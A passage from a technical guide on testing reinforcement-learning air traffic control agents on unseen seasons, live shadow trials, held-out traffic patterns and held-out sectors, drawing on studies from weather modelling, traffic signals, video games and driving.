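Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) followed the leave-one-season-out design in a weather-modelling experiment, though the result needs careful interpretation. In *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet*, they trained a model called STRATA to imitate a physics simulation of the global atmosphere. STRATA is a forecasting model rather than a controller. It predicts the next 10 minutes of weather from the current state, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. The researchers trained it on 17 days drawn from simulations of August 2016, January 2020 and October 2020.

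They then trained a second model on August and October only, and used no January data to choose its checkpoint. Each model made 24-hour forecasts from three starting times in August and three in January, all later than the training days from the same simulation.

January was somewhat harder for both models, so the second model's raw January error would have overstated the effect of the missing season. Hu and colleagues instead compared how much each model's error grew between August and January. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error of the model trained on all three months rises from 1.00 to 1.10, and the second model's error rises from 1.20 to 1.45. The increases are 10% and 21%. Dividing 1.21 by 1.10 gives 1.10, so the missing season adds about 10% to the error. This is the same correction as comparing an agent with a reference controller, except that it uses ratios instead of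 differences.

In the real experiment, leaving January out of the training data raised wind error by 4–11% and temperature error by 7–19% at forecast times from 6 to 24 hours. Forecasts of moisture and rain were about as good as if the model had trained on January. The researchers argue that a few weeks of global data already contain an enormous number of nearly independent storms, enough to learn how storms behave in any season.

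Besides its training months, the second model differed from STRATA in using smaller tiles (64 by 64 grid cells instead of 128 by 128) and in how its final stage handled positions. Hu and colleagues point out that comparing each model with its own August results removes most of the effect of these differences. It would not remove an effect that was larger in January than in August. For example, if smaller tiles worked especially poorly for the large weather systems of a northern winter, the measured effect of leaving out January would include the effect of tile size.

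The test was also narrower than the phrase "unseen season" suggests. The three January forecasts started at six-hour intervals on 25 and 26 January 2020, so they overlapped and covered nearly the same weather. The August data came from a different year, so the test cannot separate the effect of season from the effect of year. August is also winter in the Southern Hemisphere, so a model trained on the whole globe in August has winter weather in its training data, although over different land and sea, while an agent trained on a London sector in August has none.

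Air traffic agents might similarly carry some skills into an unfamiliar season better than others. Two aircraft on crossing paths pose much the same problem in any month, but winds and the main traffic flows change with the season. An agent could therefore resolve single conflicts as well as before but become somewhat worse at organising a whole sector. This is a guess based on a different field, but developers could check it by scoring single conflicts separately from complete runs.

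### Shadow trials on live traffic

Testing on live traffic is the strictest form of forward split. If developers freeze an agent on Monday and test it on Tuesday's traffic as it happens, the training data cannot include that traffic, and nobody can have chosen the agent for its performance on it. Both guarantees hold only while the agent stays frozen.

In a shadow trial, an agent receives live data but no pilot receives its instructions. Project Bluebird planned one for 2026. In the plan Karp and Iannotta describe, a one-way link carries flight data out of the operations room at Swanwick, in southern England. The agent gives instructions to simulated aircraft in the digital twin, and the researchers compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Keane and colleagues say the project aims to run the world's first live shadow trial of a sector.

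An agent working live must keep up with the traffic, which a test on recorded traffic need not require. Radar updates arrive about every six seconds, and Keane and colleagues want the connection between agent and twin to be fast enough to keep within one update. In an interview for CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS described an agent that failed an exam for trainee controllers after the team had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up in real time. The agent struggled with longer-term planning, and the team blamed a lack of processing power, not the agent's method. A test that pauses the traffic until the agent has finished planning would have missed this problem. Developers can test for it on recorded traffic by giving the agent the same time limit and computer that it will have in service.

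Live data also differ from recorded data. For recorded days, the twin can move aircraft using winds reconstructed from forecasts and later observations, but on a live day it has only the forecast. The live feed also has its own formats and delays. Keane and colleagues propose checking the feed against the historical records for the same period once these are available, and raising a warning when the data are too old. They also want the twin to detect when conditions are outside its operating domain and warn the agent, which might then hand control back to a person. A shadow trial could test whether these warnings come at the right time.

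A live trial is also slower than the twin, which can run 200 hours of one sector's recorded traffic in about 4 hours.

The greatest difficulty is that the real traffic follows the human controller's decisions, so an agent that only offers advice has no effect on what it sees next. Suppose two aircraft are on course to conflict in ten minutes, and the controller removes the conflict by turning one of them immediately. If the agent had not reacted by then, the researchers cannot tell whether it had missed the conflict or was about to act. If it had advised turning the other aircraft, it disagreed with the controller, but both solutions may be safe. Agreement with the controller is therefore a poor measure of quality. The researchers also cannot tell whether the agent's decisions fit together over half an hour, because every few minutes it faces a situation that the controller created.

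Simulated aircraft avoid this problem because they follow the agent, but they gradually drift away from the real traffic. If the agent gives an aircraft a shortcut that saves two minutes at 450 knots, the simulated aircraft ends up 15 nautical miles ahead of the real one. Controllers in neighbouring sectors are still making agreements to suit the real sector. They might send the next flight in at 32,000 feet because a real aircraft is at 30,000. In the agent's version, 30,000 feet may be free and 32,000 occupied. The agent then has to resolve a conflict that the neighbouring controller would have avoided if they could see the agent's traffic. On another day, the mismatch might make the agent's work easier. Tests on live traffic and tests on recorded traffic both have this weakness.

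Researchers can limit the drift by running many short simulations. The twin starts from the real situation, the agent controls the sector for perhaps ten minutes, and the researchers then discard the result and start again from the new real situation. Keane and colleagues propose a similar reset for testing the twin's flight predictions, returning the predicted flights to their recorded positions after each interval. Short simulations keep the surrounding traffic realistic and show what the agent would have done before the human controller acted. They are a poor test of long-term planning, so the researchers would also need some longer runs, and could report how performance changes with run length.

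Another way is to let the neighbours respond. Karp and Iannotta also describe preparatory trials on recorded traffic, in which an agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers directed the traffic above it. Pepper and colleagues confirm that people can control sectors in the twin while an agent controls an adjacent one. A live trial would need extra controllers for this, since those on duty are busy with real aircraft. Project Bluebird also plans trials with several agents in several sectors. Agents on both sides of a boundary can react to each other, but the mismatch with real traffic then moves to the outer edge of the simulated area, and any of the agents may have caused a failure.

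The human controller directs real aircraft and the agent directs simulated ones, so a difference in delay or fuel could also come from the simulator. Researchers could partly correct for this by using the twin to run the clearances that the controller actually issued and the agent's clearances through the same simulated conditions. This is slightly unfair to the controller, who would have changed some clearances if they had seen an aircraft climb more slowly than the real one did.

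A shadow trial of a few weeks would also cover only part of one season in one year, so a good result in June would not show how the agent performs in winter. To test it across seasons, the researchers would have to repeat the trial through the year, either with the same frozen agent or with one retrained on a schedule they had fixed in advance.

By early December 2026, Project Bluebird had published no results from a live shadow trial and had not said publicly whether the trial had taken place. A March article from NATS, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), covers prizes and the project's general aims. The latest evidence comes from simulated exercises in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), in which controllers watched two types of agent at work, along with displays meant to explain the agents'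 decisions. The controllers found the displays helpful to some extent, but their trust also depended on whether the agents' actions were professionally competent and whether the controllers could make sense of those actions in a live, operational context. A shadow trial could test this directly by showing controllers the agent's plans while the same traffic is in the air.

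## Holding out traffic patterns

Flight records include dates and sector names, but no label for the traffic pattern. Before developers can test an agent on an unfamiliar pattern, they have to decide what makes two half-hour periods of traffic similar, and the test result depends partly on that decision.

### Defining a pattern

A traffic pattern is a group of scenarios that resemble each other in the features that matter for controlling them. For half an hour in one sector, useful features include:

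- the largest number of aircraft in the sector at once
- the share of flights that must climb or descend to reach their agreed exit level
- the angles at which the planned routes cross
- the share of flights on each main route or in each direction
- the sector configuration, meaning which base sectors staff have merged.

Developers should calculate traffic-pattern features from flight plans, entry times and coordinations instead of recorded tracks, because the tracks include the air traffic controller's decisions. If a controller kept a climbing aircraft level to let another pass, the track shows level flight where the plan required a climb.

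The features also need comparable scales. If the aircraft count ranges from 0 to 20 and a share ranges from 0 to 1, the unscaled distance between two scenarios depends almost entirely on the count. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation fixes this, but it also gives crossing angles as much weight as the number of aircraft, and air traffic controllers might disagree with that weighting.

If many features overlap, developers can replace them with a few combined ones. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted sums of features that vary most between scenarios. Keane and colleagues require any such reduction to reproduce the original features with a small enough error. Even if the average error is small, the combined features may omit something important but rare, such as the closure of part of a sector on five days a year for reasons unrelated to the rest of the traffic.

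A clustering algorithm then groups the scenarios. In k-means, the developers choose the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm assigns each scenario to the nearest of k centres. Density-based clustering joins scenarios that have enough close neighbours and leaves the others unassigned. Some of the unassigned scenarios will be data errors, but others may be the unusual traffic that is most important to test. Sector configurations are categories with no distances between them, so it makes sense to cluster the scenarios for each configuration separately. Air traffic controllers can then review a few scenarios from each cluster and judge whether they would handle them in similar ways.

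### Three kinds of hold-out

This invented example uses only two features and replaces the clusters with a simple grid:

| Most aircraft at once | Mostly westbound | Mixed | Mostly eastbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Train | Train | Train |
| 7–12 | Train | Test: inside the range | Train |
| 13–18 | Train | Train | Test: new combination |
| 19 or more | Test: extreme | Test: extreme | Test: extreme |

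Mixed traffic with 7 to 12 aircraft lies inside the training range, because the agent has trained on quieter and busier mixed traffic and on 7 to 12 aircraft flying mostly one way. A large drop in performance in this cell would suggest that the agent has memorised particular situations.

Busy eastbound traffic is a new combination of familiar features. Such gaps can occur naturally because the time of day affects both how busy a sector is and which way its traffic flows. Flights from North America, for example, reach Britain mostly in the early morning. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, new combinations are harder for an agent if the two factors never varied together in its training. Here the agent has trained on busy traffic in two of the three columns. If all of it had been westbound, the agent could not have learned that density and direction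 vary separately.

Traffic with 19 or more aircraft is denser than anything in training. Going from 18 aircraft to 24 increases the number of aircraft by a third, but it increases the number of pairs to keep apart by 80%, from 153 to 276. Even an agent trained on dense traffic might do badly here, so this test particularly needs one as a reference.

A pattern split also needs buffers. A scenario with 12 aircraft is almost the same as one with 13, so developers should discard scenarios close to the boundary of a held-out cell. To avoid leakage between neighbouring windows, they should first split the records by day, then remove the held-out cells from the training days only. On the test days, the familiar cells show how the agent performs on new days, and the held-out cells show how much worse it does when the pattern is also new.

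An agent can also produce a held-out traffic pattern during training. Early on, it may keep aircraft in the sector for too long, so a scenario planned for 15 aircraft builds up to 20. Developers should log the traffic that develops in each run and check how much of it belongs to a held-out cell.

### Checking coverage

Developers also need to know which traffic patterns the training scenarios cover. Keane and colleagues suggest several checks for the data behind their twin's models, including one from European regulatory guidance. The same checks work for an agent's scenarios.

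One way to find gaps in the data is to divide the feature space into hypercubes, the cells of a grid with one dimension per feature, and count the samples in each. This works well for a few features. Three features in five bins each give 125 cells, but ten features give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Project Bluebird has at most about 4,000 days of records since 2016, which would make 192,000 half-hour windows for one sector. Even if every window fell in a different cell, 98% of the cells would be empty. Many of the empty cells would describe traffic that can't occur, and the counts wouldn't distinguish these from real gaps. Developers could instead check every pair of features, which takes 45 grids of 25 cells, or 1,125 cells, but they would miss any gap that involves three features at once.

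Density-based clustering avoids the empty cells because it forms clusters only where there are scenarios. But it relies on close neighbours being similar, which becomes less true as the number of features grows. If scenarios were spread evenly over two features, a square containing 1% of them would span 10% of each feature's range. With ten features, a hypercube containing 1% would span 63% of each range, so scenarios in the same neighbourhood could differ greatly. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem less severe, but it is still a good reason to reduce the number of features before clustering.

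With tens of millions of records, comparing new data with a full clustering model may also take too much memory. Keane and colleagues therefore suggest storing an outline of each cluster, its convex hull. This is the smallest region that contains all the cluster's points and every weighted average of them. A new scenario x is inside if

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the cluster's scenarios and the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. The covered region is the union of all the hulls.

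A single hull around every training cell in the grid above would include the untrained middle cell and half of the busy eastbound one. Separate hulls can reveal such holes, but only if the scenarios around a hole fall in different clusters. With more features, hulls tend to exclude too much ordinary traffic instead. A hull covers the whole range of the features only if there are scenarios at every corner of that range, and the number of corners grows from 4 for two features to 1,024 for ten.

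### What happened when traffic patterns changed

Road traffic signals provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can change the demand at a junction without changing the junction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained two controllers for a simulated four-way junction. They trained one on a single demand pattern, A, which set how many vehicles an hour travelled between each pair of roads, and the other on patterns A, B and C. They then tested both on three new patterns and compared them with actuated signals, which adjust green times when detectors register vehicles. The comparison was demanding because they had optimised the actuated signals separately for each test pattern.

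They also measured how much the patterns differed, on a scale where 0 means identical:

| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from nearest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both controllers beat actuated signals on most traffic movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | The three-pattern controller did much better than the other on the busier movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | The three-pattern controller beat actuated signals on most movements, while the other caused longer delays than they did on two eastbound movements |

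Training on B and C brought the training data much closer to D and F but hardly any closer to E, and it helped a lot only on D and F. Both controllers trained for 5,000 simulated hours, so the benefit came from variety, not extra practice. The variety also did little harm, since the two controllers performed about equally well on A. But D and F differ from each other by only 0.103, so D, E and F are closer to two independent tests than three.

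On pattern D, even the three-pattern controller caused slightly longer delays than actuated signals for two left-turning streams of 60 vehicles an hour. It had learned to minimise total delay, and small streams add little to that total. An air traffic agent could similarly neglect a few aircraft crossing a busy main flow, so developers should report results for each flow separately.

Traffic held out under a different label, such as "weekend", may still resemble the training traffic. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller on weekday demand at a junction in Kuwait and tested it on the weekend. The average delay was 27.2 seconds per vehicle on weekdays, 25.9 on Friday and 26.6 on Saturday. Compared with actuated signals, the controller reduced delay by 34% on weekdays and Saturday and by 25% on Friday.

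Friday's smaller advantage may be due mostly to lighter traffic, which leaves less delay to remove, rather than to unfamiliarity. The controller also had a simple task, since it set only how long each green light lasted, between 15 and 60 seconds. It had trained on full 24-hour days with both quiet and busy periods, so the weekend probably contained few kinds of queue that were new to it.

Changing the roads as well as the traffic produced much larger failures. *CROSS* (2026) introduces a controller that sorts traffic into six learned patterns and adapts its decisions to them. The paper trained this controller and two other learned ones on three artificial road networks, then tested all three on five sets of real traffic from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. On the hardest training network, completed trips had an average delay of 152 seconds under *CROSS* and 570 seconds under Max-Pressure,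 a fixed rule that responds to queues.

The order reversed in the real cities, where Max-Pressure had the shortest delays in all five tests and *CROSS* had delays two to three times as long (53 seconds against 26 in one Jinan test). Unicorn, another learned controller, had easily beaten fixed-time signals on the hardest training network but did worse than them in every Jinan test.

No controller was trained on the real cities as a reference, so some of the reversal may reflect roads that suit Max-Pressure. The result also shows that checking coverage by arrival rate alone can mislead. Vehicles arrived at rates of 39 to 230 a minute in the real cities, well inside the training range of 6 to 752.

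### How many distinct scenarios training needs

The best-known measurements of how much variety an agent needs come from video games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 computer-generated levels, with the same total amount of practice, and tested them on new levels. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and even with 16,000 they did noticeably worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. Agents that received a new level every time during training did best.

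*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

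These numbers also depend on the agent. In both studies, larger neural networks did better on new levels after training on the same number.

The size of a generalization gap can also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained Procgen agents with one that acted at random. In the game Miner, trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they drew each action from their learned probabilities, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which was below the random agent's 1.17. In Heist, longer training raised scores on the training levels well above the random agent's but did not improve scores on new levels.

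Developers of an air traffic agent should test it with the same action rule it will use in service. They could also compare it with a minimal controller that issues only the clearances each flight needs to reach its exit level. In quiet traffic, the minimal controller might do nearly as well as the trained agent, and a high score would then be weak evidence of what the agent had learned.

More recent work with language models separates the effect of variety in training problems from the effect of quantity. *RLVE* (2025) trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of automatically checked problem. Performance on unfamiliar kinds improved as the number of kinds increased, but adding more problems of a single kind was not enough. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) kept the total at 20,000 problems but spread them over four kinds of programming task instead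 of one. The model then did better on mathematics tests, which were outside its training.

For air traffic, this suggests choosing training scenarios from many clusters instead of adding more days of the most common traffic. If each day counts as one distinct scenario, one sector's 4,000 days of records provide about as many scenarios as the number of levels CoinRun agents needed to avoid substantial overfitting. But a day of traffic is not equivalent to a game level, so developers should measure how many days their own agents need. They could train agents on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 days, with equal total practice, and check whether the score on held-out days is still rising as the number of training days grows.

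Generated traffic can supply more test scenarios. *BlueSky-Gym*, by Groot, Leto and colleagues, describes seven air traffic tasks that follow Procgen's approach. The software randomly generates each scenario within set limits, such as the number of aircraft or the size of the airspace, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. However, new scenarios from the same generator are only new samples of familiar patterns. To hold out a pattern, developers need control over the generator's settings, for example to train with up to 10 aircraft and test with 15. The survey of zero-shot generalisation criticises Procgen because researchers can choose only a random seed and so cannot easily test one factor at a time.

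### Novelty that no feature describes

Clusters reflect only the features that developers thought to include. An agent can pass every cluster hold-out and still fail when something else changes.

CoinRun is a clear example because its coin is always at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places after training, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Training on more levels would not necessarily have helped. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and often ran straight past the coin. The training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was in the same position in all of them.

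Recorded traffic could contain similar regularities. If the main airports are south of a sector, nearly all northbound flights may be climbing and nearly all southbound ones descending. An agent might then learn to climb any northbound aircraft, regardless of the aircraft's agreed exit level. Every cluster would share this regularity, so holding out one cluster would not expose the mistake.

Developers can search the records for features that never vary or that always vary together, then vary them independently in the simulator, for instance by giving a northbound flight a lower exit level. A little variation in training may be enough to prevent the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it wherever it appeared in the test.

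This search depends on someone thinking of the right feature. A forward split, which holds out later traffic, does not, because real traffic changes in ways that nobody has listed. Developers should therefore use a pattern test alongside a forward split, not in place of one. They can also repeat the clustering with different features to see whether their conclusions hold. When an agent fails, they can ask controllers what the failed scenarios have in common. If that feature is not on the list, they should add it and define the patterns again. They then need fresh scenarios to test the improved agent.

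## Holding out sectors

Developers can measure how well an agent's skills carry over to new airspace by keeping whole sectors out of training. A new sector has different boundaries, routes and agreements with neighbouring sectors, so what the agent learned elsewhere may not work there. Tests on new days or traffic patterns don't include these changes. An agent may not need to be tested on held-out sectors if it will only work in the ones it trained on, just as human controllers don't qualify for every sector.

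### Leaving one sector out

In leave-one-sector-out testing, developers train an agent on every sector except one and test it on the missing one. They repeat this with a different sector missing each time. For K sectors, the result is

(1/K) × the sum over k of J(π₋ₖ, k),

where π₋ₖ is the agent that trained without sector k. As with repeated forward splits, the average describes the training method. London's 32 base sectors would take 32 agents. Holding out eight groups of four neighbouring sectors would take only eight.

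Merged sectors complicate the split. If staff merge sectors 1 and 2 at night, developers who hold out sector 2 must also drop the merged sector from training, because it contains sector 2's routes. The agent then loses sector 1's night traffic too. Developers can reduce this loss by grouping sectors that are usually merged and holding out whole groups, since most merged sectors then lie inside one group.

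How long the agent has to act depends on the sector's size and where its routes cross. At 450 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute, so it crosses a 90-mile sector in 12 minutes and a 45-mile one in 6. If two routes cross 60 miles inside the boundary, the agent has 8 minutes after an aircraft enters, but only 2 if they cross 15 miles inside. An agent that has learned to watch how fast one aircraft climbs before clearing another could run out of time in a sector where routes cross close to the boundary.

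Agreements with neighbouring sectors also differ. For example, flights to a nearby airport may have to leave one sector 10,000 feet lower than they entered it, but stay level in the next. At 2,000 feet a minute, the descent takes 5 minutes and 37.5 miles, so the agent has to start it at least that far from the boundary. Developers can change these features one at a time in a simulator, for example by altering the exit levels but not the routes, to find out which one causes a drop in performance.

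### Why a new sector also needs new dates

Neighbouring sectors handle many of the same flights. An aircraft passing from sector A to sector B enters B at the same level and time as it leaves A. An agent trained on Tuesday's traffic in A and tested on Tuesday's traffic in B has already trained on many of the test flights, in the same wind.

Training on a sector beyond B can reveal even more. Flights enter that sector where B's controller sent them, so their entry positions partly show how the controller resolved the traffic in B. This may not help an agent much if it learns by trial and error, but developers can avoid the problem by holding out dates as well as sectors:

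| | Training days | Held-out days |
|---|---|---|
| Training sectors | Used for training | Familiar sector, new flights |
| Held-out sector | New sector, some familiar flights | New sector, new flights |

The bottom-right cell is the clean test. The difference between it and the cell above, corrected for difficulty, is the performance lost by moving to a new sector. Keane and colleagues suggest comparing generated scenarios with held-out real data from "different days or sectors". For neighbouring sectors, it would be safer to use data that differ in both day and sector.

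Developers could instead remove the held-out sector's neighbours from training. This gap is less reliable, because a long flight may cross several London sectors in an hour and some of them will lie beyond it. A gap is more useful for keeping the agent from learning part of the held-out sector's layout, since routes continue across the boundaries with neighbouring sectors. The neighbours can stay in training if the agent will work in a sector surrounded by ones it knows, but they should be removed if the claim is about distant airspace.

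### An early test on workload

An early study of new sectors, Gianazza's *Analysis of a Workload Model Learned from Past Sector Operations* (2017), dealt with prediction rather than control. The model, a large set of small decision trees, used six measurements, including the number of aircraft, the flow expected over the next hour and the sector's volume, to predict whether a sector's workload was low, normal or high. Gianazza labelled the workload low if staff had merged the sector with others, normal if they had opened it as it was, and high if they had split it.

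In earlier work, Gianazza trained such a model on one week of French traffic and tested it on another week in roughly the same sectors. It was right 82% of the time. For the new test, Gianazza divided the sectors into seven groups and held out each in turn. Accuracy fell to about 76%.

The loss of 6 points is only a rough measure of how much accuracy falls on a new sector, because Gianazza sampled the data differently in the two studies. All seven groups also came from the same two weeks of October 2016, so the test held out sectors but not dates. The data covered 163 elementary sectors, which staff cannot split further, and 369 combinations of them. Gianazza describes no rule for keeping a combination in the same group as its parts. When a combined sector is open, its workload counts as normal and that of its parts as low, so the same aircraft at the same moment could appear in both training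 and test data. Accuracy on new sectors might have been lower if the test had also held out dates and kept each combination with its parts.

In elementary sectors the model was right 82% of the time, higher than its overall score, but it recognised 90% of the low-workload cases and only 51% of the normal ones. These figures imply that about 79% of the cases were low-workload, so a rule that always answered "low" would have been right almost as often. Gianazza concluded that the model probably overfitted the elementary sectors, perhaps because there were no high-workload examples for sectors of that size.

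The sector's volume may have contributed to the higher score in the earlier study. Volume is fixed and differs from sector to sector, so a model can use it almost as a label and learn how busy each sector usually was. This helps when the model is tested on a new week, but not when it is tested on a new sector.

### An agent on three unfamiliar layouts

The most direct evidence about control comes from *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026), which simulates future air taxis that fly slowly at low altitude and can hover. Each aircraft runs a copy of the agent, which can change only the aircraft's speed. Once a second, the agent chooses to speed up or slow down by 5 knots, or to keep its current speed. It is rewarded for flying near the aircraft's desired speed when no conflict is expected.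 It is penalized for predicted conflicts, for losses of separation (within 5 nautical miles) and, most heavily, for near mid-air collisions (within 500 feet).

The agents trained on about 75 days of simulated traffic in a circular sector with a radius of 30 nautical miles. Two routes crossed it at an angle that changed at random. Aziz and Wei then tested the agents on three other layouts. In the first, three routes merged at one point. The second added a four-way crossing after the merge. The third represented airspace without fixed routes, so each route ran between random points on the boundary and bent at a random point inside.

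They compared neural networks with one, two and three layers, training each version three times and averaging the results over 1,000 test runs. These are the figures for the one-layer version, which they judged the best:

| Layout | Aircraft per run | Desired speed (knots) | Near mid-air collisions per run | Time in loss of separation per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–20 | 60–120 | 0.005 | 1,016 |
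| Merge | 1–20 | 110 | 0.001 | 30 |
| Merge and crossing | 1–20 | 110 | 0.000 | 97 |
| Random routes | 1–10 | 60–120 | 0.003 | 1,569 |

The last column adds up the time for every pair of aircraft. Counted in one-second steps, 1,016 is about 17 minutes.

On two of the three new layouts, the agent lost separation for less than a tenth as long as in training. It did better because those layouts were easier, not because it controls unfamiliar airspace better. They were easier partly because every aircraft had a preferred speed of 110 knots, so fast aircraft did not catch up with slow ones. Training also included routes that met almost head-on, where changing speed affects when two aircraft meet more than whether they do. An older type of network that Aziz and Wei used for comparison also improved on those two layouts, from 2,191 in training to 225 and 556.

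The comparison with the random routes is skewed the other way. Their average is about 1.5 times the training average, but those runs had at most 10 aircraft while training runs had up to 20. Aziz and Wei also report results by the largest number of aircraft in the sector at once. The training layout averaged 1,120 with 6 to 10 aircraft, and the random routes averaged over three times as much, 3,626, with 7 or more, although the two bands don't match exactly. The random routes were also the only layout where an aircraft that had lost separation could leave the simulation early by slowing to a stop, which probably shortened the recorded times.

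Even at equal traffic levels, some of the difference would come from the layout. An agent that can only change speed may have no good solution when routes cross at random, even if it trained on those routes. Aziz and Wei did not train a reference agent on the random routes, so their figures do not show how much of the loss came from unfamiliarity.

Comparing the networks is more informative, because they were all run on the same layouts. The three-layer network generalized much less well than the one-layer network. It spent less time in loss of separation in training (899 against 1,016), but far more on the merge (713 against 30) and on the merge with a crossing (599 against 97). Developers who chose by time in loss of separation on the training layout would have picked the wrong network, although its higher number of near mid-air collisions there would have been a warning. Aziz and Wei suggest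 that the deeper networks may have needed more training or optimized too heavily for the speed reward.

A better test would use the same number of aircraft, entry times and desired speeds on the old and new layouts. The driving benchmark *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applies this idea by matching each unfamiliar route in a simulator with a familiar counterpart, so that the difference in score mostly reflects the changes introduced. An air traffic test would still need a reference agent.

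### Why relative coordinates help

Aziz and Wei designed the agent's inputs to work in any layout. It does not receive its position on a map. For each other aircraft it receives the distance to the 5-mile and 500-foot limits, an indicator of whether separation is already lost, and three quantities measured from its own point of view:

relative bearing = direction to the other aircraft − own heading

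radial velocity = Δv · e

tangential velocity = Δv · e⊥

Here Δv is the other aircraft's velocity minus the agent's, e is the unit vector pointing towards the other aircraft, and e⊥ is e turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The radial velocity is negative when the two aircraft are getting closer.

An aircraft in one sector might fly east at 100 knots while another, 8 miles to its north, flies south at 100 knots. The other aircraft is 90 degrees to the left, its radial velocity is −100 knots and its tangential velocity is 100 knots. In a different sector, an aircraft might fly south while another, 8 miles to its east, flies west, both at 100 knots. The agent receives the same inputs in both sectors despite the different headings, so whatever it learned in the first applies in the second without further training.

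With map coordinates, the agent would have to learn this separately for each place and direction, or learn that place and direction don't matter. It could also learn that conflicts happen at a particular point in one sector, which would mislead it in other sectors. Aziz and Wei changed the network and the reward along with the inputs, so their results do not show how much the coordinates contributed.

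*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) reports a similar result from motor racing. Its agents, each trained on one circuit, adjust a car's steering and speed controller using the car's state and the stretch of track just ahead, without track coordinates. On the unfamiliar Laguna Seca circuit, a standard learned agent did 63.7% better than the paper's baseline, and four versions with an improved training method did 65.6% to 68.6% better. The baseline was a different kind of controller, so the effect of leaving out coordinates is again unknown.

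Relative coordinates can also remove information that an agent needs. Aziz and Wei's agent does not receive other aircraft's planned turns, which may have hurt its performance on the random routes. An en route agent also needs the sector's boundary, each flight's route and its agreed exit level. Developers can express these in relative terms too, as the distance to the boundary, the turn towards the next waypoint and the feet left to climb. This gives the agent the information it needs about the sector without letting it recognise the sector by position.

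### Agents that train and test in one sector

Many studies of air traffic agents do not test them in new sectors. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their agents in a single artificial sector called X-Plus. The agents learned to turn aircraft in steps of 10 degrees. During testing, software combined consecutive steps into one clearance, so seven right turns became "turn right 70 degrees".

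In the hardest task, an agent had to keep two aircraft on their routes and apart from each other. Over 100 test runs it lost separation once, compared with nine times for an agent that had learned to choose from 37 possible actions. This supports the training method, since both agents faced the same kind of traffic. But one random process generated both the training and the test scenarios, varying only the routes and starting positions of two Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet. The test therefore covered only new samples from a familiar sector, and we can't use its result to predict how the agent would do elsewhere.

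Carvell and colleagues could test the same agent in a sector with different crossing angles with little extra work. Its inputs, such as the turn to the next waypoint and the distance from the centre of the route, are already relative, so they would not need to change.

Artificial sectors can also add variety to training. London's 32 base sectors are far fewer than the thousands of levels that video-game agents needed. Developers could train on hundreds of generated layouts, as Aziz and Wei did with their crossing routes, and keep real sectors for the test. This would test whether skills learned there carry over to real airspace, where routes and agreements have developed over decades.

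### Holding out cities

In driving, the regional split by Poh and colleagues puts parts of all four cities into each set, so it tests driving on new streets but not in new cities. Holding out one London sector and training on the rest is a similar test for air traffic.

Holding out a whole city is a stricter test. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from training, two models lost about 11 points there but less than a point in the other cities, so the smaller training set was not the main reason for the drop. The baseline that receives only the car's own motion lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the drop probably comes from general differences in how people drive there.

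The models' predicted maps help explain the rest. Models trained on the standard split could predict roads that no camera could see. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DiffusionDrive scored 0.65 on hidden road and 0.66 on visible road after training on the standard split, but 0.48 and 0.54 after training on the regional split. It had evidently memorized the layout of places in its training data. Two models that Poh and colleagues trained without any map task still did better in familiar places.

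The choice of split can change the measured gap between models. On scenes excluded from both training sets, DrivoR led DiffusionDrive by 5.7 points after standard training and by 8.3 after regional training. The four models ranked in the same order both times, but the difference in the gap could change a decision about whether DrivoR is worth a higher price.

On nuScenes, which covers Boston and Singapore, a geographic split raised the average collision rate of the model SparseDrive from 0.08% to 0.79%. The two versions were tested on different scenes, which may account for part of the increase.

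*CityGen* (2026) introduces an even harder test on nuScenes. Models train only on data from Singapore and are tested only in Boston, where they must drive on the other side of the road. A reference model trains on the full dataset for comparison.

### Human controllers qualify for particular sectors

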